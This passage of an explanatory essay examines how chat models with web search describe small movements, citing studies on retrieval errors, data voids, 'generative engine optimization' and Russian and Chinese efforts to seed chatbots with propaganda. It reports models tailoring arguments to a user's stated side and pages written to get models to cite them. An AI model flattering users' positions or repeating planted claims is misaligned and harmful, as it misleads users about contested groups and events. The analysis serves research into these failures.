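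An ordinary coverage score could miss a model changing its arguments to suit the user's position. Suppose that a reference set contains five arguments for a ban and five against. The model gives a supporter all five arguments for the ban and one against, and gives an opponent the reverse. Both answers cover six of the ten arguments, so both score 60 percent, yet they have only two arguments in common. Researchers who test how models treat a movement should therefore ask the same question as a supporter, an opponent and a neutral user, and report how much the answers overlap.

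A user can avoid some of the effect by asking neutrally, or by asking again from the other side. Neutral wording won't help as much if the model guesses who is asking. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested 12 models on 150 invented users and found that every model inferred details about users that the evidence didn't support. The rate of unsupported inferences was 44.8 percent for users who fitted stereotypes and 37.0 percent for those who defied them. The study did not test whether such guesses change a model's political answers. If they do, someone who mentions a vegan recipe in one conversation might later get a more sympathetic account of the fur campaign without ever mentioning politics.

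## What web search changes

A chat model that searches the web doesn't have to rely on what it learned about a movement in training. If a user asks what the Lisbon community teaches about marriage, the model can look up the community's website. Zhao and colleagues tested some models on rare subjects both with and without search, and most of those did better with search. But the answer then depends on which pages the model finds and how it uses them.

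### From question to citation

Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) describe the usual steps of answering a question with web search in *MILLSTONE*. The system turns the user's question into search queries and retrieves pages that may be relevant. It picks out the passages that best match the question, ranks them by relevance, date and source credibility, and writes a summary, usually with links. Each step can make a small movement's views more or less prominent in the answer.

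The query determines which pages can turn up. A user who confuses the Lisbon community with Spiritism might ask, "Why does the community hold séances?" A search for those words will mostly find pages about Spiritism, although the community forbids séances. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested how chatbots with web search handle such mistakes. They planted a false detail in each of 100 questions about recent news, so that the right choice was "Insufficient information to answer." Four models that scored 88 to 96 percent on normal questions scored 19 to 70 percent on these. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64 percent of the time. The questions were all in English and deliberately tricky, so ordinary mistakes may mislead chatbots less.

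The search can then return only pages that the company's system can use. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5 percent of its answers about BBC stories, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did and GPT-5 almost never did. Suzgun and colleagues think this is partly because the BBC restricts AI companies' crawlers and some companies comply. As in training, such restrictions may favor a small movement's open site over a newspaper's. But the models that didn't cite the BBC still answered most questions correctly from other sites, so a newspaper's unfavorable story about the movement may still reach a model through those sites.

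Few of the pages a search returns end up in the answer. The chatbots in the BBC test cited an average of 1.3 to 4.0 links per answer. The community's page on marriage may be the closest match to the question, but a ranking that favors well-known or recent sources could place a newspaper article above it.

When a model summarizes a source, it can also lose distinctions, such as the difference between what the founder taught and what members now believe. Misreading a correct source caused only 3.3 percent of errors in the BBC test, but the questions in that test had short factual answers, like a date or a place, and a doctrine is easier to distort.

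Citations let a reader go to the community's own page even when the summary is poor, but they are weak evidence that the answer is right. GPT-5 gave links in 98 percent of its answers and ranked fifth of six for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro gave them least often and ranked third. The list of links can also be incomplete. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from GDI, which tracks disinformation, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 searched in two ways, only one of which produced citations.

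### Errors on 2,100 news questions

The BBC test ran for 14 days in February 2026. Each day, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 multiple-choice questions for each of six BBC services, based on the service's latest stories, and six chatbots answered all of them. The chatbots got 88.1 percent right overall, with scores ranging from 69.0 percent for the older GPT-4o mini to 95.6 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Accuracy was 16 to 17 points lower in a one-day trial without answer options.

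Three language models then sorted the 1,497 errors by cause:

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Found nothing relevant, or too little | 38.8% |
| Found a relevant page that gave different details | 32.7% |
| Gave the answer in an unusable format | 9.2% |
| Overrode the evidence with the model's own reasoning | 8.2% |
| Other, such as misreading the page or confusing two people | 11.1% |

The first two causes are retrieval failures and together account for 71.5 percent of the errors. That figure is approximate, because all three judges agreed on only 54.5 percent of the errors. The chatbot helps write the query and choose the source, so a better search engine alone would not prevent all of these failures.

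Some answers in the second row may not be false. A BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7 percent of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language sources put the figure at 10 to 12 percent. A chatbot that used the English sources was marked wrong, regardless of which figure is more accurate. Similarly, a model might faithfully report a sociologist's account of the Lisbon community that differs from the community's own.

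Accuracy was 79.3 percent in Hindi and between 88.9 and 91.3 percent for the other five services, which publish in English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi. They wrote fluent Hindi, so Suzgun and colleagues mainly blame retrieval, which often led the chatbots to English pages with different details. English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions.

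That lead is small (3.1 percent of citations, compared with 2.2 percent for the top Hindi-language site), and it doesn't show that most citations were to English pages. The researchers also sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have favored English results. BBC Hindi also runs more local stories, which the chatbots did worse on everywhere. When the researchers compared stories on the same topic, the gap shrank but remained.

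A movement that publishes in Portuguese would not necessarily suffer as much, since four of the five non-English languages scored within 2.4 points of English. The movement's obscurity may matter more than its language. Failed searches were concentrated on local details and little-known names, and the researchers expect worse results for sources less prominent than the BBC.

### Data voids

In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) define a data void as a search for which the available information is limited, missing or deeply problematic. One of their examples is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. Most of the results for it were pages that companies generate automatically for every American town. Anyone who wrote a few pages about the place and made them easy for search engines to find could have reached the first page of results. Most users would have seen only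 that page, because fewer than 3 percent of Bing searches led to a second.

In a data void, where little has been written on a topic, whoever writes the pages largely controls the answer. Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024) notes that search engines never told users there was too little information and always tried to return something. A chat model can do better by telling the user when it found only one source and who wrote it.

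Sometimes a movement fills a data void with its own pages. Golebiewski and boyd report that hardly anyone except white supremacists made websites using the phrase "black on white crime." Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015, wrote that searching for it had led him to a white supremacist group's site. After the murders, journalists wrote about the phrase, which gave search engines other pages to show. White nationalists then moved to a new phrase.

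A group's opponents can also fill a void in search results. When a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in 2017, there was almost nothing online about him or the town. People on Twitter and Reddit set out to link him to Antifa, a loose anti-fascist movement. Within hours, Newsweek ran a headline that attributed the claim to far-right media, but search results cut the headline off before the attribution. Someone who had never heard of Antifa could have first learned about it from a false accusation.

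Search results can describe the same movement mainly through its members or mainly through outsiders, depending on the query. Suppose the Lisbon community calls its marriage vow "the second promise", a phrase nobody else uses. A search for the phrase returns only the community's pages, so the answer will probably match what members believe but omit what former members say about divorce. A search for the community's name returns news about the court case, and an answer based on that news may not explain the vow. A model that ran both searches could describe the belief and the accusation and attribute each to its source.

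### Arguments for one side

Triedman and Shmatikov tested what happens after the model receives the pages. They took 107 American controversies, such as whether a vegetarian diet is beneficial, from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, along with human-written arguments for each side. Models had to choose one of two positions, first with no arguments and then with arguments that were all on one side, split three to one, or evenly balanced. Five models answered on all 107 issues, and four others answered only on the ten on which the first five disagreed most.

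The five models often agreed before they saw any arguments. On 26 issues, the share of answers favoring a given side differed by no more than 10 percentage points across the models. On 12 others, at least two models differed by more than 80 points.

Arguments could change these answers greatly. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers were evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. They always favored removal when the model was given only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97 percent of the time when it was given only arguments against. A single dissenting argument could also have a large effect. Llama 3.1 405B's answers were always negative about the Affordable Care Act when it was given only arguments against the law, but only 6.7 percent were negative when one argument in favor was added.

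For each issue, the researchers calculated an "open-mindedness" score:

score = 100 × (sum of weight × change in the share of answers for one side) ÷ 9

The sum includes only the mixes of arguments that reversed the model's usual answer. One-sided arguments have a weight of 1, three-to-one mixes have a weight of 2, and balanced mixes have a weight of 3. The table shows the average scores.

| Model | All 107 issues | Ten most disputed |
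|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | – | 10.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | – | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o | – | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7.1 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| Grok 3 mini | – | 5.7 |

These scores look low partly because of the formula. A model that is certain of its view and switches completely, but only when most of the arguments oppose it, gets 1 point for the one-sided arguments and 2 for the three-to-one mix. That is 3 out of 9, or a score of 33. Claude Opus 4's score may also reflect something other than persuasion. It refused to take a position on gun control 83 percent of the time without arguments, but such refusals largely disappeared once it was given arguments, even balanced ones.

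All nine models are now obsolete, and the forced choice measured their verdicts, not how well they described either side. Still, the results suggest that one well-argued page, whether by a small movement or its opponents, can matter a great deal to the movement if the search finds it.

### Writing pages that models will cite

In January 2026, two effective altruists spent an hour checking whether chat models recommend the charities their movement favors. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok six questions in private browsing mode and scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched evidence-based charity recommendations.

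| What the question asked for | Mean score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| The world's best charities | 4.3 |
| The best charities for helping others | 4.2 |
| The charities with the most impact | 3.5 |
| Ways to help more people | 3.2 |
| The best African non-profits | 2.2 |
| Ways to help animals | 1.3 |

Grok averaged 3.7, Gemini 2.9 and ChatGPT 2.8. When asked about the best charities, the models consistently mentioned GiveWell and the Against Malaria Foundation, which GiveWell recommends. On Africa, they mostly listed the largest organizations. On animals, they wrote about pets, wildlife and sponsoring individual animals, and barely mentioned farms. But when the testers asked why, all three models described the scale of farmed animal suffering and cited sources close to the movement. The models could find this material but had not used it to answer the general question.

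In a test, ChatGPT based much of one answer on a single page from a website of doubtful quality. The testers thought the page's plain-English web address and clear headings had helped ChatGPT find it. A comment below their results suggested that charities publish question-and-answer pages and blog posts in the words people type into a chat model.

This is plausible advice, but nobody in the exercise published such a page to see whether the answers changed. The testers also supported the movement and scored answers by their own judgment, so a low score means an answer conflicted with their views or left out their causes, not that it contained a mistake. The exercise also couldn't separate what the models found by searching from what they had learned in training.

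Any group can use the same technique, because clear headings and familiar wording work equally well for true and false claims. The Lisbon community could publish a page called "What do we teach about marriage?" and a hostile group could respond by publishing a made-up scandal under an equally clear heading. Companies already sell this service as "generative engine optimization." *AI Manipulation*, a web page by the disinformation researcher Carl Miller, reports more than 50 such firms and estimates the market at about $1 billion in 2025.

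### Attempts to seed chat models with propaganda

Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the Pravda network, about 150 sites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots rather than human readers. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 percent of answers to relevant questions.

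Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute that this shows successful manipulation. They criticize NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, not publishing them all, and counting answers that labelled a claim as disinformation. In their own test, they asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each question four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Only 5 percent of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8 percent cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the citations came in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories and that reliable outlets had not covered. They conclude that these gaps in reliable coverage, or data voids, explain the citations better than deliberate seeding does.

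These explanations are compatible, however. A propagandist can create a void by inventing a story that no reliable outlet has reason to cover, then fill it. The study's findings fit what one would expect if the network gets its claims into search results. If the network had changed what models learn in training, its claims might appear in answers to many kinds of questions, and the study found little sign of that.

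How alarming the results look depends largely on which questions researchers ask. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10 percent matched Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from the propaganda itself, and the rate was even lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. GDI asked only about topics with little or no mainstream coverage, and found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70 percent of their answers.

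GDI's figure includes answers that attributed a claim and questioned it. When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude gave a good answer, reporting that the Russian Ministry of Defense claimed so and adding that it could find no independent confirmation. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 percent of the answers in which it repeated one, and Mistral did so in 48 percent. These are about 20 and 34 percent of all their answers on these topics. Those rates are still high, but few people would ask these questions unless they had already seen the claim.

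Euronews (2026) reports on a third test, in which researchers at the British think tank Demos took 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group that the Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded. They collected 3,000 answers from five models. About one in six answers supported the claims, 31 percent used them without mentioning their origin, and 52 percent refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

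Open state media may reach more users than covert networks do. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO-accredited center, examined 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 election from four AI search assistants. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6 percent of answers in Russian, 9.8 percent of those in English and 4.0 percent of those in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1 percent of the citations to these sources, and most of the rest were to Russian state media and institutions.

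The assistants cited these sources most often on well-documented topics, so data voids can't be the main explanation. Citations also did not increase before the election, so Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues blamed the assistants' choice of sources more than a coordinated campaign. However, a long-running campaign might also produce a steady level of citations. The assistants' answers were generally factual, but the assistants rarely identified the sources as state-affiliated, which readers need to know to judge what facts those sources might have left out.

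Lin and Blachez (2026) report in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* that 11 AI tools repeated pro-China false claims 33 percent of the time in Mandarin and 24 percent in English. Members of a minority persecuted by a government may therefore get a less reliable account of their situation in the language they speak at home.

Chat models may still be better than an ordinary search. NPR and NewsGuard tested them with 30 questions based on false Chinese, Iranian and Russian stories. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse.

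Blocking known propaganda sites is only a partial remedy. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, it retrieved listed sites for only one answer, down from 30 of 34. But about as many answers agreed with the false claims as before, possibly because other sites had repeated them. A block list could also do more harm to an unpopular religion than to a government, because the religion may have only one website.

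### Missing facts and the weight of sources

Search is good at supplying missing facts. On the BBC's questions for the United States and Canada, turning it off cut the chatbots' accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points. A model that never learned when the Lisbon community's founder was born can get the year right from one reliable page. It can also retrieve the news that the community changed its teaching on divorce last year, which older training text wouldn't include.

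A model that finds more pages still has to decide which sources to use and how much space each deserves. If eight of ten pages about a community concern a court case, a summary may be mostly about the case, even if every sentence is true and every link works. Leaving out six of those pages might produce a better description of the community's beliefs, but it could also hide a serious accusation. The right balance depends on whether the user wants to understand the community, join it or report on it.

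Users can make some of this choice themselves by asking separately for the community's own statement, an independent scholar's account and a former member's criticism.

Researchers could measure how much the mix of sources matters by controlling which pages a model reads. They could give the model eight pages by a group's critics and two by its members, then reverse the numbers, making sure that both sets explain the group's teaching on marriage correctly. If the model's description of that teaching changed, the cause would be the weight it gave to each side rather than missing facts.
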